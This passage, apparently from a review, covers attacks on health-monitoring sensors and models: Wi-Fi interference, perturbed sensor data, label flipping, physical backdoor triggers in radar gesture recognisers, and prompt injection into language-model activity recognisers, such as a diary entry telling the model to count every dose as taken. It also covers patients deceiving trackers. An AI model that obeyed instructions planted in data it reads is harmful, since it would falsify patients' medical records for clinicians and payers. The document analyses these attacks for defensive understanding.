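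In *IS-WARS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues carried out a physical attack on Wi-Fi activity recognition in an apartment building. Ten volunteers performed five activities while a small ZigBee transmitter, a low-power type found in smart-home devices, interfered with the Wi-Fi signal. The attacker had to be within radio range and know which channel the system used, but did not need access to its computer. The researchers also tried an ordinary ZigBee device sending its own traffic nearby.

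| Condition | Wi-Fi packets received | Activities recognised correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No ZigBee device | 87.6% | 93% |
| Ordinary ZigBee device | 49.1% | 76% |
| Attacking device | 84.1% | 53% |
| Both devices | 47.4% | 59% |

The ordinary device destroyed more packets, but the surviving ones were less distorted. The attacking device let most packets through in a distorted form, so someone checking only connection quality would have noticed little. Accuracy also fell by 17 points without an attack, so a bad reading from such a system is weak evidence of tampering.

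Huang and colleagues describe 53% as close to random guessing, but guessing among five activities would be right 20% of the time. Resting was the easiest of the gentle activities to disguise. The system mislabelled it 61% of the time, usually as something involving hand movement. The paper's example of the danger is a fall that the system mistakes for an everyday activity, but the reported results concern activities such as resting, walking and entering or leaving a room.

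Other groups have had similar success. *WiAdv* fooled Widar3.0, a Wi-Fi gesture recognition system, in more than 70% of attempts on average. *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing*, from 2024, tested 35 participants over three months and reported success rates of 90.5% against activity recognition and 83.8% against a system that identifies people by their effect on the signal. The second figure matters for any programme that tracks who is moving as well as how they move.

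### The device and the app

A compromised phone or app can change readings before they leave the device. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) studies this kind of attack on services that classify readings in the cloud. The attacker trains a generator, much as Kurniawan and colleagues did, and uses it to alter each window of sensor data before it goes to the service.

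The attack produced the chosen label for 98% of windows in MotionSense, a dataset of 24 people carrying an iPhone, and for 97% in the UCI phone data. It also succeeded 91% of the time against a system that recognises people by their walk. On MotionSense, the attack changed the data by an average of 0.08 in the data's units, while random noise averaging 0.5 fooled the model only 20% of the time.

Those figures assume that the attacker has 70% of the recordings used to train the classifier. Chathoth and Lee also tried the attack with recordings that the classifier had never seen, which is closer to an outsider's position. With a tenth of the dataset, the attack still worked at least 95% of the time on both activity datasets. But the average change rose to about 0.75, more than in the random noise, making the attack much less stealthy.

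The attack may also need more access than Chathoth and Lee describe. They say the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs, but they train the generator by passing gradients back from the classifier's error, which normally requires the classifier's internal weights or a good substitute for them.

This is an evasion attack because the attacker does not interfere with the classifier's training, although the title calls it a backdoor attack. The study's 2% figure is the share of training recordings the attacker needed to build the generator, not the share of a training set an attacker would have to corrupt to plant a backdoor.

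### The stored record

Anyone who fully controls the app has simpler options than computing a change to the readings, such as copying a genuine recording of a smoke-free hour over the hour in which the wearer smoked. This is false data injection, since it replaces the readings before the model receives them. The model would then correctly report that the recording contains no smoking. Wang and colleagues list this kind of replay among the possible attacks on motion data.

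The event record is even easier to falsify, at least for people with permission to edit it. An employee could delete a detected cigarette or add a dose of medicine without touching the sensor or the model, so a better model would not prevent this. Some programmes also let wearers correct the record. In the wristband trial by Bold and colleagues, smokers added cigarettes that the device had missed. Unless the record shows whether each event came from the sensor or a person, a later reader cannot tell a correction from a false entry. These risks follow from how such systems store data, and none of the experiments described here tested them.

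### Wrong labels in the training set

Label flipping is a form of poisoning that gives training examples the wrong labels and leaves the recordings untouched. A tiny smoking detector shows the effect. Suppose it measures only how long the hand stays near the mouth and has learned from ten gestures:

- Smoking: 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.9 seconds
- Other: 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 seconds

The detector gives a new gesture the majority label of the three most similar labeled examples. For a smoking gesture of 2.4 seconds, these last 2.3, 2.5 and 2.0 seconds and are all labeled "smoking", so the detector classifies it correctly. If an attacker relabels the 2.3- and 2.5-second examples as "other", the vote becomes two to one for "other" and the detector fails to detect the smoking. A gesture of 1.9 seconds is still classified as smoking, because two of its three nearest examples kept their labels.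 The attack changes a fifth of the labels and does the most damage near the changed examples.

In *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System*, Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues (2022) flipped randomly chosen labels in the UCI phone data and trained four kinds of model on the altered data. The table lists the accuracy of each.

| Model | No labels flipped | 1% | 5% | 15% | 30% |
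|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 94% | 93% | 77% | 39% | 19% |
| Decision tree | 86% | 83% | 65% | 35% | 18% |
| Random forest | 92% | 92% | 84% | 56% | 27% |
| Boosted trees | 96% | 93% | 83% | 55% | 27% |

With 30% of labels flipped at random, the neural network and the decision tree did little better than guessing among six activities. These losses are surprisingly steep, because 70% of the labels were still right and a forest that pools many examples would normally follow the majority.

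Radar results suggest a smaller drop in accuracy. In *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping*, Singha, Bi and colleagues (2024) recorded 10,650 examples of six hand gestures from 25 volunteers. When they flipped 20% of the labels, accuracy fell from more than 96% to about 70%. At the same rate, the accuracy of Shahid and colleagues' neural network fell to 27%. The two studies used different sensors and models, so neither gives a rate of label flipping at which health monitors in general would fail.

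Singha and colleagues also found that the choice of wrong label matters. Their more accurate model, which learns by comparing pairs of examples, performed worse when they swapped labels between gestures with similar paths, such as pushing and pulling, than between dissimilar ones. Random flips did the most damage. Swaps between similar gestures also help an attacker because a person checking the recordings would struggle to spot them. A health dataset could well have the same weakness, since eating and smoking both bring a hand to the mouth, but neither study tested this.

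An attacker's access to the labels depends on how the developer collects data. Shahid and colleagues put the risk close to zero when researchers record volunteers under supervision. The risk is much higher when members of the public send in recordings they have labelled themselves. Developers may also buy data or pay another company to train the model. Activity datasets are often small, so a few dishonest contributors can have a large influence. If 30 people supply equal amounts of data, two of them supply 6.7% of it.

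Both groups recovered much of the lost accuracy by checking or correcting labels before training. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (Mithsara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model for these checks and corrections.

### Backdoors

A backdoor makes a model behave normally until a particular signal, the trigger, appears. To put one in the small smoking detector, the attacker this time leaves the ten examples unchanged and adds two more. Both are real smoking gestures, lasting 2.3 and 2.5 seconds, but each begins with a sharp tap of the wrist and is labelled "other". Suppose that when the detector compares two gestures, a tap in only one of them counts as much as a one-second difference in length.

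If a smoker makes a 2.4-second gesture without a tap, the detector still labels it "smoking", because the three nearest examples are unpoisoned. With a tap, the two poisoned examples are closest and outvote the third, so the label changes. A developer who tested the detector on ordinary gestures would find nothing wrong, because a backdoor stays hidden unless somebody happens to test its trigger. Such testing can reveal label flipping, which lowers accuracy for everyone.

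In *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, Bi, Singha and colleagues (2025) built a working backdoor attack on radar sensing. The trigger was a piece of aluminium about two inches square, worn on the body, that changes the reflected signal even under clothing. The attacker contributed a small portion of poisoned training examples and had no access to the developer's computer. For instance, when someone wearing the metal pushed a hand forward, the system could report a pull.

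Bi and colleagues report a high attack success rate on their prototype, which used a 76–81 GHz radar and six hand gestures performed by three participants in a dormitory hallway. The attacker knew the recogniser's general design and built a copy to decide where to place the metal trigger. Using a physical trigger makes the attack more realistic than changing stored data. It is unclear how well the attack would work in other homes, because the study had few participants and used a single hallway for training.

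A watch would need a different trigger, because metal in a pocket does not change the watch's accelerometer readings. A distinctive movement is the obvious candidate, but neither this study nor Chathoth and Lee's tested it.

### Text that misleads a language model

Some recognisers turn the motion signal into a written description and ask a language model what the person was doing. Wang and colleagues describe the model's input, called the prompt, as

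$$p = s \oplus d \oplus c$$

where $s$ is the developer's instruction, $d$ is the description of the movement, $c$ is any added context, and $\oplus$ means joining the texts. The language model receives all of this as one stretch of text, with no reliable way to tell an instruction from data. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts an instruction where the system expects data, and the model may follow it.

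An assistant might read a day's motion summary together with the patient's diary and report whether the patient took their medicine. A patient with no programming skill could change that report by writing an instruction in the diary to count every dose as taken, even if every sensor reading was correct. An outsider could try the same thing if the assistant also reads messages or documents that other people send. No experiment in *AegisAgent* covers such an assistant, so this is an inference from how the recognisers work.

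Wang and colleagues tested 15 kinds of manipulation on five recognisers, using three public datasets of everyday activities. The accuracy of one recogniser, IMUGPT-2.0, fell from 85–92% to 45–53% across the three datasets. The attacker could alter the prompt and had full knowledge of the model.

These figures are weaker evidence about hidden instructions than they seem, because the study counts sensor noise, synonyms, irrelevant text and even spelling mistakes, such as "siting" for "sitting", as prompt injection. IMUGPT-2.0 also uses written descriptions to generate artificial motion recordings, which are then used to train an ordinary classifier. Misleading text therefore corrupts its training data, which is closer to poisoning than to fooling a system that interprets a patient's signal.

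Across all five recognisers, about 60% of originally correct answers became wrong. That measure counts any wrong answer, so it doesn't show that an attacker could make the system report a chosen event, such as a dose of medicine. The success rate also looks oddly uniform. With GPT-4o as the final classifier, it is 62.2% for all five recognisers, and with each of the other language models it is again the same for all five. Five separate experiments are unlikely to agree to a tenth of a percentage point each time.

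Wang and colleagues also rated the danger of the resulting mistakes from 1 to 5. Mistakes caused by manipulated instructions and context averaged 3.0, compared with 3.55 for noise and drift in the sensor signal and almost 4 for combined attacks. Hidden text is a serious concern mainly because it is so easy to write. The study gives no strong evidence that it does more harm than a corrupted signal.

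### Who could use these routes

A patient would most plausibly interfere through the inputs the programme itself provides, by answering a confirmation question falsely, adding or removing an event where the app allows it, or writing misleading text for a language model to read. If the detector learns from the wearer's answers, as in Bold's trial, false answers also poison its training data.

Backdoors are impractical for most patients because an attacker must contribute to the training data before monitoring starts, and most patients join a programme after the developer has trained the model. Sound and radio attacks require someone with technical skill near the patient, and that person gains little without a personal reason to falsify the patient's readings. Employees and contractors could change stored records and training labels, since they already have access and may need no special skill.

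Computing changes to sensor readings inside an app currently takes a specialist, but the specialist may be needed only once. After training, Chathoth and Lee's generator runs on the user's side and alters each window of sensor data automatically. Someone could build it into an app that a patient installs without understanding how it works. The phone's security would still have to let that app change the readings, which the experiment assumed.

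All of these attacks took place in test rooms or on research datasets, and none involved a patient in treatment or a detector of pills, cigarettes or meals. An attack during a patient's care could be hard to recognise, because a cigarette hidden by interference leaves the same gap in the record as one the detector missed. A clinic that keeps only the final events cannot check the original sensor signal.

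## Wearers who deceive the device

A wearer can produce a false reading without touching any software. When someone sits on the sofa and shakes a phone, its working sensor records real accelerations, which the step counter can count as steps. Even a clinic that keeps the original signal will find nothing altered in it. The wearer can find a movement that works by trial and error, without computing anything, by checking what the device counts after each attempt.

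A person can deceive the device by imitating an activity, weakening the signal of an activity they are doing, taking the device off, or giving it to someone else. The first two methods work only if the classifier misidentifies the activity. With the other two, the readings are accurate, but they are misinterpreted if someone assumes that the patient was wearing the device. For example, a watch left on a bedside table correctly records no movement, and a watch worn by a friend on a run correctly records running.

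Deliberate removal is hard to recognise because honest people also leave their devices off for much of the day, as the smokers did in the trial by Bold and colleagues. A 2013 review, *Real-Time Human Ambulation, Activity, and Physiological Monitoring*, cites a study in which people wore their monitors for an average of 13.9 hours a day. The review also warns that it is difficult to tell whether somebody is wearing a monitor or moving it by hand.

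### Paying people to fool a phone

In *Making Activity Recognition Robust against Deceptive Behavior*, Saeb, Körding and Mohr (2015) measured how well people can deceive an activity tracker when they have a reason to try. They gave 14 healthy adults aged 23 to 38 a phone each that recorded acceleration and rotation 50 times a second. The participants first sat normally for five minutes and walked normally for five minutes. The researchers used these recordings to train a random forest for each person, which labelled the activity "sitting" or "walking" every second, based on four-second windows of data.

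The participants then tried to make the phone detect walking while they sat and sitting while they walked. They could do anything as long as they stayed in the chair or kept walking. The phone beeped whenever it detected the true activity, so they knew at once whether a trick was working. Each trial lasted up to five minutes, and participants earned $2 if the phone gave the wrong label more than half the time. After each success, the researchers retrained the classifier with the deceptive recording and the participant tried to fool the new version, until the participant failed or had completed ten trials.

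Four of the 14 participants never fooled the classifier, but most got it to give the wrong label more than 95% of the time in their first attempt. Their success rates fell gradually as the classifier learned from each trick. To fake walking while seated, most people shook the phone by hand, either back and forth, in circles or like a swinging arm. Others put it in a pocket and moved their legs or torso. To hide walking, most walked very smoothly, while others changed their pace or used the hand holding the phone to soften each step.

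It is unclear how many rounds of retraining it took to stop them. The paper's abstract gives five for some participants, while its results section gives one to three for everyone who succeeded at least once. *You Can't Fool This Activity Tracker*, Northwestern University's press release about the study, gives up to six. All three figures are below the limit of ten, so every participant eventually failed. The classifier may have learned to resist them, or they may have run out of ideas when the next success was worth only $2.

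### Testing on other people

Insurers' customers won't volunteer recordings of their own cheating, so a classifier that needs such recordings from each person is of little use to an insurer. Saeb and colleagues therefore tested whether deceptive recordings from some people help to detect deception by others. They trained one set of classifiers on normal recordings only and another on both normal and deceptive recordings, then tested both sets on deceptive recordings from people outside the training data. They used the same number of training examples for each set, so the second didn't have the advantage of more data.

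| Training data | Accuracy with one person in training | Accuracy with thirteen people in training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal recordings only | about 38% | about 47% |
| Normal and deceptive recordings | about 59% | about 84% |

The increase from 38% to 84% reported in the abstract and press release reflects both the addition of deceptive recordings and an increase from one training person to thirteen. The deceptive recordings added about 21 percentage points with one training person and 37 with thirteen. Training on more people without any deceptive recordings added only 9 points and left the classifier slightly worse than a coin toss. Accuracy on normal walking and sitting hardly changed, so the extra training did not make the system worse for honest users.

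Saeb and colleagues write that the benefit of deceptive recordings does not depend on how many people are in the training data, and that it was largest, by a negligible margin, with two people. This is hard to reconcile with the gains of 21 and 37 points. The benefit varied considerably between test participants, though it was always positive.

The classifier also handled the two kinds of deception differently, which the overall accuracy does not show. With deceptive recordings from one person, it correctly labelled walkers who were pretending to sit 41.3% of the time. With recordings from thirteen people, this rose to 88.8%. For seated people pretending to walk, the figures were 75.8% and 75.2%. Adding people therefore made it much harder to hide walking but no harder to fake it, and about a quarter of the windows from seated people pretending to walk were still classified as walking.

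A programme that pays for exercise loses money when people fake walking. Saeb and colleagues mention a life insurer that offered a 15% discount to customers who were active for at least 15 minutes a day. If an insurer simply added up the windows labelled "walking", someone shaking a phone to fool the thirteen-person classifier would need about an hour to collect those 15 minutes, which is longer than it would take to walk them.

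The 84% figure probably overstates how well the classifier would resist a determined person. It comes from stored recordings of people trying to fool classifiers trained on their own movements. Nobody tried to fool the thirteen-person classifier directly, using its beeps to find a movement that worked. In the main experiment, participants often found a new trick after the first one stopped working.

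The study also covered only walking and sitting. Saeb and colleagues note that with more labels, such as running, driving and climbing stairs, a deceptive movement could be mistaken for any of several activities, making deception harder to handle. They expect the method to work with wearables but left that test to others. A watch would rule out some tricks, since the wearer can't shake it without moving the arm. But eating and smoking detectors rely on arm movements, which a person could presumably mime with an empty hand, though Saeb and colleagues did not test this.

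### Giving the device to someone else

*Anti-Cheating* (Alshurafa, Eastwood and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In "self-inflicted" cheating, patients shake the device to increase their activity points or rewards. In "impersonator" cheating, they give it to a friend who exercises for them. The researchers built a classifier for each kind and tested both classifiers on Wanda, a remote monitoring system they were using in a study of 90 African American women at risk of cardiovascular disease.

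The classifier for self-inflicted cheating had to distinguish deliberate shaking from walking and running, and from driving and playing video games, which can also shake a device. Its accuracy was above 90%, and its area under the curve was 99%. The area under the curve is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen cheating recording a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so this classifier would misrank about one such pair in 100. For impersonation, the average accuracy was also above 90%, but the area under the curve was 94%, so about six pairs in 100 would be misranked.

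Impersonation is harder to detect because the movement is real. The classifier has to learn from earlier recordings how a particular patient moves, then notice when somebody else is moving. This works only if the patient made those recordings. If the friend had worn the device from the first day, the classifier would learn the friend's walk and might flag the patient as the impostor. "Collaborative non-adherence", which Singh and colleagues study in opioid monitoring, is the same handover with more at stake. A later section examines checks that a sensor is on the right body.

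According to Saeb and colleagues, participants in the 2014 study shook their phones while seated because the researchers asked them to. The classifier therefore learned to recognise cheating done on request, and the study did not test whether people could still cheat once the classifier had been trained on their tricks. Saeb and colleagues did test this, at least for each person's own classifier, but they left out impersonation. They acknowledge that someone could put a phone in a clothes dryer or attach it to a pet. In the press release, Saeb says the system can't recognise a tracker on a dog.

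### When deception pays

Whether a wearer would bother depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Deception pays when

$$R \cdot p_a > C + F \cdot p_d$$

where $R$ is the reward, $p_a$ is the chance that the programme accepts the false record, $C$ is the cost of the effort, $F$ is the penalty and $p_d$ is the chance of detection.

Suppose an insurer takes $90 a year off the premium of customers who exercise regularly, and one customer gives his watch to a sister who runs. He would pay $20 a year to avoid the trouble of passing it back and forth. The insurer accepts such records 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time it detects the deception, and the customer loses the discount and pays a $200 penalty. His expected discount is $81, and the effort and expected penalty together come to $40, so he can expect to gain $41 a year by cheating.

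If the insurer detects 30% of such cases, the wearer's expected reward falls to $63 and his expected costs rise to $80, so he would do better to stop. He breaks even at a detection rate of about 24%. Without the $200 penalty, he would risk only the discount, and the insurer would have to detect about 78% of cases to make the deception unprofitable. A penalty can therefore make up for a weak check. But an honest customer would face the same penalty whenever the check was wrong, which limits how far an insurer can fairly raise it.

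In practice, the two chances need not add up to 100%, because an insurer might reject a strange record without accusing anyone, leaving the cheat with neither reward nor penalty. The terms also include things other than money. A patient may value a clinician's approval, which adds to the reward, and many people dislike lying, which counts against cheating.

The methods differ mostly in how much effort they take. Anyone able to walk has little reason to shake a phone for an hour to earn credit for 15 minutes of walking, but handing a watch to someone who was going to run anyway takes almost no effort, however long the run. If the formula is roughly right, programmes should worry more about impersonation than about shaking, although Saeb and colleagues tested only deception by the person carrying the phone. Their participants faced no penalty, and a five-minute trial with an even chance of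 success was worth $1 on average.

Some people would gain by appearing less active. Saeb and colleagues cite a Canadian law firm that used a client's tracker data to show the lasting effects of an accident. They do not suggest that the client cheated, but a claimant in that position would have a reason to record as little movement as possible, and could easily do so by leaving the tracker in a drawer.

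Researchers who pay attention to these incentives try to raise the chance of detection. *A Gamified Mobile Health Intervention to Promote Physical Activity* (2026), a randomised trial with college students, tied each smartwatch to one participant's account. Every week, the researchers audited a random 10% of participants by comparing seven days of readings on the device with the readings the server had received. If each week's sample is independent, a participant has a 65% chance of at least one audit in ten weeks. The audit could reveal edited records or a swapped device, but it would probably miss a friend wearing the participant's watch, because the device and server readings would still match.

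### What insurers and health programmes pay for

Insurers still reward recorded activity. The business newspaper Mint reported in September 2026 that Indian insurers collect step counts and records of gym sessions, swimming and cycling, and that customers earn points they can exchange for benefits such as discounts on renewal premiums or preventive care. Some programmes also collect sleep data and logs of food and water, and customers can falsify any log they type in without having to trick a sensor.

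An executive at one of these insurers, Universal Sompo, told Mint that the programmes reward healthy behaviour, do not penalise customers who don't join and do not affect how claims are settled. But an executive at another, IFFCO-TOKIO, said that the effect on premiums and claims depends on each policy's terms. Neither comment is about faked activity. If a programme only withheld the points from a customer who cheated, the penalty in the formula would be zero.

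The US government has started to pay for results in health care. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Its ACCESS model, a ten-year experiment that began in July 2026, pays organisations to treat chronic conditions with the help of technology. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* specifies that the payments go to the organisation, not the patient, though the organisation may waive the patient's share of the bill. The organisation therefore has a direct financial reason to prefer favourable readings. CMS has not reported that any organisation in the programme cheated.

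Until the end of 2027, an organisation can earn $180 to $420 for a patient's first year, depending on the condition, according to CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*. CMS withholds half of its own share until the year is over. If at least 50% of the organisation's patients have met all their targets, it receives the full amount. If fewer have, the payment falls in proportion, but never below half.

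Under these rules, an extra success earns an organisation more money only if its success rate is between 25% and 50%. In that range, each additional patient who meets the targets slightly raises the payment for every patient. In the best-paid group, which includes patients with diabetes and heart disease, that adds $672, twice Medicare's 80% share of the $420 ($336), ignoring a separate deduction for duplicate care elsewhere. Above 50% or below 25%, an extra success adds nothing, although CMS may expel organisations that fall below 25%. An organisation at 45% therefore has far more reason to accept a doubtful reading than one at 60%.

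CMS protects some measurements better than others. Blood pressure must come from a validated upper-arm cuff that transmits each reading with its time and source. Nobody may type in the values, and each submission must average at least three readings. Cholesterol and long-term blood sugar come from blood tests. But patients may report their own weight from a home scale, and questionnaires measure success in treating pain, depression and anxiety. Even the cuff's transmission presumably identifies only the device, so someone other than the patient could be wearing it.

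Many of the targets also depend on the patient's starting measurement, so a false first reading can be as useful as a false last one. A patient who weighs 100 kg meets the improvement target by losing 5%, to 95 kg. If the first reported weight is 105 kg, the target becomes 99.75 kg, which the patient has almost reached before treatment begins. CMS says it will watch for suspicious patterns, may ask for device logs and can take back payments that an organisation cannot substantiate.

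Steps and exercise do not count towards payment at present, so shaking a phone would earn an ACCESS organisation nothing. However, CMS says it may add a measure of fitness or physical activity for heart, kidney and metabolic conditions in later years. Vaidya (2026), in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, reports that the programme will also take in lung disease, substance use disorder and tobacco cessation. The payment document covers only the original four groups of conditions, none of which has a target for smoking or drug use. If CMS chose a wearable to verify that someone had stopped smoking, the deceptions in this section would affect Medicare payments directly, whereas a biological check would avoid most of them.

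Other insurers may follow. TechTarget's *CMS taps Verily, Noom, 150+ others to participate in ACCESS model* reports that CMS selected more than 150 organisations for the first round and large private insurers, including UnitedHealthcare, Humana and Cigna, have pledged to adopt similar payments. Landi's *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions* (2026) reports that officials also want to align the programme across payers.

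### How often people cheat

None of these sources measures how many patients or policyholders deceive their devices. Saeb and colleagues measured how often people succeeded when paid to try, so ten successes among 14 volunteers does not mean that 71% of customers would cheat an insurer. Researchers suggested the dog and the clothes dryer as possibilities and did not report a case of either.

Running a cheating detector on real customers would not directly give the rate either. Suppose that 50 people in 1,000 cheat, and that the detector catches 90% of cheats and clears 90% of honest people. It would flag 45 cheats and 95 honest people, or 14% of everyone, when the true rate is 5%. The insurer can correct for this if it knows the detector's error rates:

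$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{share of cheats caught} - \text{false-alarm rate}} = \frac{0.14 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.05$$

The correction uses a detection rate measured in experiments where people cheated on request, and real cheats may be subtler. If 5% of customers cheat and the detector catches only 60% of them, it flags 12.5% of all customers, and the same correction gives a cheating rate of about 3%.

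Random audits like those in the trial with college students could produce a better estimate, because the researchers don't choose whom to check out of suspicion. The CMS rules allow both random audits and audits prompted by unusual data, but only the random ones could show how common a problem is. An auditor would still need a way to find out what the person had really done, because comparing the device's readings with the server's doesn't show that.

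## Medication adherence

A swallowed medicine reaches the blood and urine, so researchers can check a device's record of doses against a biological test, which they can't do for a recorded walk. Many of these comparisons come from tuberculosis, where treatment lasts for months and missed doses can lead to drug resistance. *Measuring Tuberculosis Medication Adherence* (Subbaraman, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) reports that clinical trial patients who missed more than 10% of doses had about six times the risk of a poor outcome.

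To take a dose, a patient removes the pill from its package, puts it in the mouth, swallows it and keeps it down long enough to absorb it. Each way of measuring adherence detects only one of these steps, so the others must be inferred. The table lists the methods roughly from the weakest proof of ingestion to the strongest.

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves unobserved |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The patient's statement | Every physical step |
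| Returned pills | How many pills are left | Where the missing pills went, and when |
| Electronic container | The time of each opening | Whether the patient swallowed anything |
| Wrist-gesture detection | An arm movement typical of taking a pill | What the hand held, and whether the patient swallowed it |
| Video | The pill, the face and an apparent swallow | Whether the pill came out again afterwards |
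| Ingestible sensor | A signal from a swallowed sensor | Whether the body absorbed the drug |
| Drug level | The drug or its breakdown products in the body | Exactly how many doses the patient took |

The order of containers and gestures is debatable. A gesture comes closer to the mouth, but a container at least holds the prescribed medicine.

### What patients say and what is left over

Subbaraman and colleagues made unannounced home visits to 650 people with tuberculosis in India and tested their urine for isoniazid, one of the standard drugs. The test found none in 77 people, which suggests they had taken no dose for at least two or three days. Of these 77 people, 59 told the researchers they had not missed a dose in the previous four days.

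Asking people when they had last missed any dose worked better. It identified 40 of the 77, perhaps because an old lapse is easier to admit than a current one. But it also flagged 127 people whose urine did contain the drug.

Answers about medication are still self-reported when people give them on a smartwatch. In *Translating digital healthcare to enhance clinical management*, a protocol for monitoring people with Parkinson's disease, participants tap "yes" or "no" on a smartwatch when a dose is due. The protocol describes this method as objective, but the watch records only the answer and the exact time of the tap, not whether the person took the dose.

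Counting the remaining pills did no better in India, though it seems harder to fool. A quick look at each person's pill supply raised doubts about only 16 of the 77. People who want to seem adherent can throw pills away, as participants apparently did in VOICE, an HIV-prevention trial.

*Use of a Novel Artificial Intelligence Platform on Mobile Devices* (Bain, Shafner and colleagues, 2017) cites an analysis of eight psychiatric trials with 1,765 people on active drugs. Blood tests indicated that 12.8% to 39.2% of participants were non-adherent, depending on the trial, while pill counts, available for five of the trials, indicated 0% to 5.1%. Software can now count pills in patients' photographs, the task studied in *Objective Assessment of Medication Adherence Through Automated Pill Detection*, but even a more accurate count can't show whether patients took the missing pills.

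### Opening the package

99DOTS, a low-cost system that India's tuberculosis programme has used on a large scale, combines a container with self-report. Staff wrap each blister pack in a paper envelope. Taking out a dose reveals a hidden phone number, which the patient calls for free to report the dose.

*Evaluation of the Accuracy of 99DOTS* (Thomas, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compared the calls of 597 patients with urine tests taken during unannounced home visits. The study counted a patient as adherent if the system had logged a call between 6 and 48 hours before the visit. *The performance of digital technologies for measuring tuberculosis medication adherence* (Zary, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of 13 studies, breaks down the results in full.

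| | Drug in urine | No drug in urine |
|---|---|---|
| Patient had called | 368 | 28 |
| Patient had not called | 157 | 44 |

As a test of whether people were taking the medicine, the calls had a sensitivity of 70%, because 368 of the 525 people with the drug in their urine had called. The specificity was 61%, because 44 of the 72 people without the drug in their urine had not called. Thomas and colleagues presume that the other 28 called without taking their doses. A health worker who phoned everyone with no recent call would find that nearly four in five were taking their medicine.

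Health workers do make such calls, and they add a dose to the record if the patient says they took it. These additions corrected the record for 78 people who had the drug in their urine, but they also marked 16 of the 44 people who did not as having taken a dose, so specificity fell to 39%. Thomas and colleagues suggest that patients hesitate to admit a missed dose to a health worker.

The same step had an even larger effect in Uganda. *Implementation, feasibility, and acceptability of 99DOTS-based supervision of treatment* reports a median adherence of 58.4% from patients' own calls and 99.4% after health workers added doses to the record. Both figures come from reports, not drug tests, so the true rate could lie between them or outside that range.

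An electronic pillbox records each opening automatically, so no phone call is needed. Zary and colleagues include a study of 665 people taking preventive treatment for tuberculosis infection, in which no one whose box showed good adherence had too many pills left. The box therefore had a specificity of 100% against pill counts, but a person who opens the box every day and throws the pill away would pass both checks.

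Urine tests are a better check on a pillbox's accuracy, but the results vary. In a Chinese study of 319 patients in the same review, the box correctly recorded no recent opening for 105 of the 110 people without the drug in their urine. In a Tanzanian study of 37 patients, the box recorded nearly perfect use for 12 of the 15 people who failed a urine test. The Tanzanian study compared six months of openings with a few urine tests, so some of the disagreement may come from timing.

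Pillboxes also miss real doses. *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Early Cognitive Decline*, a study of sensors in older people's homes, warns that many people move their pills into weekly organisers. Others dislike carrying a conspicuous box. These habits can also corrupt training data. *AIMI* (2025), which forecasts whether patients will take their medicine, uses pillbox data that count a day without a record as a day without medicine. If someone took a pill from another container that day, the model is accidentally trained on a false label, with much the same effect as a label-flipping attack.

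### Recognising the gesture

A smartwatch can record the movement of taking a pill no matter where the patient keeps the pills. Odhiambo, Ablonczy and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Medication-Taking Gestures Using Machine Learning and Accelerometer Data*, gave 28 adults a smartwatch, a bottle and placebo pills to use at home. The participants had an average age of 27, and most were college students. Each person recorded ten gestures a day, in their usual way for five days and following a script for another five. The script ran from opening the bottle to drinking water and closing the bottle.

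The researchers trained a neural network on these 2,800 gestures and on earlier recordings of six people eating pizza, 12 smoking and 27 jogging. The joggers had carried a phone at the waist instead of wearing a watch.

The network's "medication" labels were correct 96.5% of the time and its "other" labels 94.5% of the time. The paper mislabels these figures as true-positive and true-negative rates. The network detected 7,412 of 8,120 medication windows, for a true-positive rate (sensitivity) of 91.3%, and wrongly flagged 271 of 12,495 other windows, for a true-negative rate (specificity) of 97.8%.

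The detector would probably perform worse in daily use than it did in the test. Eating pizza, smoking and jogging leave out most of a normal day, including drinking a glass of water, which *Medication Management Initiatives Using Wearable Devices*, a review, lists as a movement that resembles taking a pill. Odhiambo and colleagues also duplicated some gestures to balance the activities before they split the data into training and test sets, so copies of one gesture could have ended up in both sets. However, the abstract says that the medication gestures in the test were new to the network.

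*Assessment of Smart Watches for Management of Non-Communicable Diseases* reports that an earlier method, which looked for the twist of a pill cap, had a very high false-positive rate because people open other bottles in much the same way. *DoseMate*, a more recent wrist-worn system, was trained on real pill-taking gestures, but its examples of other activities came from existing datasets, as did those for Odhiambo's network. A detector trained this way may partly learn to recognise differences between the datasets, such as the device or its position, instead of the gesture.

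Even a perfect gesture detector would not show that anyone swallowed a pill. Odhiambo's participants used placebos, which was reasonable because the arm moves the same way whatever the pill contains. It would presumably move in much the same way with a vitamin tablet or an empty hand, and the classifier would still identify the gesture correctly.

The study did not test this kind of faking. Its participants logged their own gestures at home, and a researcher then checked the recordings and caught many honest mistakes. For instance, 103 logged gestures lasted eight seconds or less, and all 20 that the researchers examined were invalid, probably because the participant had pressed start and stop in quick succession. But the researchers could not tell from an accelerometer trace whether the participant had swallowed the placebo.

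### Two doses in 5,760 windows

In Odhiambo's test data, about 39% of the windows came from medication gestures. The share is much smaller in real life, because sixteen waking hours contain 5,760 ten-second windows and a patient may take only two doses in that time.

Suppose a detector has a specificity of 99% and finds both doses. If each dose fills one window, the other 5,758 windows produce about 58 false detections. Only two of the day's roughly 60 detections, about 3%, are real. To limit false detections to one a day, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.98%.

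Odhiambo's network would produce more false detections, over 200 in a 16-hour day, if its 2.2% error rate carried over to a whole day of wear. It used windows of 150 readings at 25 a second, so each window lasts six seconds (the paper says 1.5) and 16 hours contain 9,600 of them.

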